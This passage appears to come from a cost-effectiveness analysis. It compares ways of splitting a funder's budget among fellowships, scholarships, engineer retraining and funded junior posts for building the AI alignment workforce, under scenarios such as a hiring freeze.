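| Total | 69 | 209 | 178 | 160 | 335 | 298 | 234 |

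The scholarships are the slowest program and the most exposed to a freeze. By the end of year 3, the funder would have spent about $10 million on them and, in a freeze, would have nobody at work. Losing half the junior posts would reduce the five-year total by 30 percent, compared with 11 percent for the freeze.

The large apparent advantage of fellowships is misleading, partly because only the junior posts come with salaries. By year 5, other employers would be paying 326 of the 335 people. If each person costs $150,000 a year, that comes to about $49 million a year, about what the whole program spends in five years. Also, so many fellows already compete for junior posts that most of the fellows' jobs would probably have gone to someone else just as good.

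Suppose that 20 percent of the jobs taken by fellows would otherwise have stayed empty or never existed, and that the share is 40 percent for scholars, 60 percent for retrained engineers and 90 percent for the funded junior posts. These shares are guesses, though their order follows from the evidence on where the shortages are. With them, the number of people added to the field after five years falls from 335 to about 138.

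A different split does better on this measure, with $19.8 million for retraining 330 engineers, $19.6 million for 56 junior posts, $6.1 million for 150 fellowships, and $4.2 million for 24 scholarships reserved for government jobs that need a clearance.

| After five years | Equal split: at work | Equal split: added | Second split: at work | Second split: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 335 | 138 | 299 | 158 |
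| Hiring freeze | 298 | 122 | 272 | 145 |
| Half the junior posts gone | 234 | 105 | 244 | 135 |

The second split places fewer people in jobs in a normal year but adds more people to the field in every scenario. Its advantage is greatest when junior jobs disappear, because experienced engineers don't depend on them. The result depends heavily on the assumption that 20 percent of fellows' jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. If that share is about half, the two splits are level in the normal scenario, and above that the equal split is better.

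On these figures, retraining costs about $200,000 per person added and a funded junior post about $520,000, but $300,000 of each junior post pays for two years of work, whereas employers pay the salaries in the other programs. Spending the whole budget on retraining would require more than 800 security engineers willing to switch, and almost none of them would become alignment researchers. In the second split, the junior posts are the only large part that helps alignment and evaluation, and the host has to supply a supervisor for each one.

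Neither split pays for the managers and operations staff who let an organization grow. Żurek reports that senior operations staff are especially scarce and that a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. The retraining money could therefore cover some experienced managers as well as engineers. The cost per person would be similar, but the managers would need longer to learn the field.

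The funder could commit money for two years, rather than fix the split for five, and ask each employer who hires a fellow whether the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If close to half say yes, it should move money back toward fellowships. Employers may be too polite to say no, so the funder should also ask how many other qualified people applied.
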